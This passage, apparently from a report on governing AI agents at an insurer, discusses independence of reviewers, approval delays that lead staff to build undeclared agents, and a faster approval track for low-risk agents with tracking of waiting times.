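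Reviewers who answer to the product's owner have reason to be lenient, since the owner may influence their pay and promotion. The framework describes a similar problem when the IT department runs oversight. Risk and compliance staff first see an agent at a quarterly meeting, after the main choices are final, and can only accept or veto it. At the insurer, reviewers report to the head of risk, and a member of the risk team attends the weekly meeting. Auditors can also compare the reviewers' first drafts with their final reports to see whether serious findings became milder after the owner read the drafts.

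Slow approval can push staff towards tools that nobody oversees. The *CSA Quick Reference* describes firms where every agent needs a legal review, the wait grows to six weeks, and departments start building agents in personal accounts to avoid the queue. A monthly committee can cause such a delay even with enough staff. If it sends back half of the requests at each meeting for more information, approval takes a month and a half on average.

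PwC warns that a single process for every use of AI creates bottlenecks. The insurer should let one member of the risk team approve low-tier agents within five working days and leave the rest to the committee. It should also track waiting times and the number of undeclared agents it finds. If waiting times fall while the number of undeclared agents rises, staff may have stopped asking for permission.
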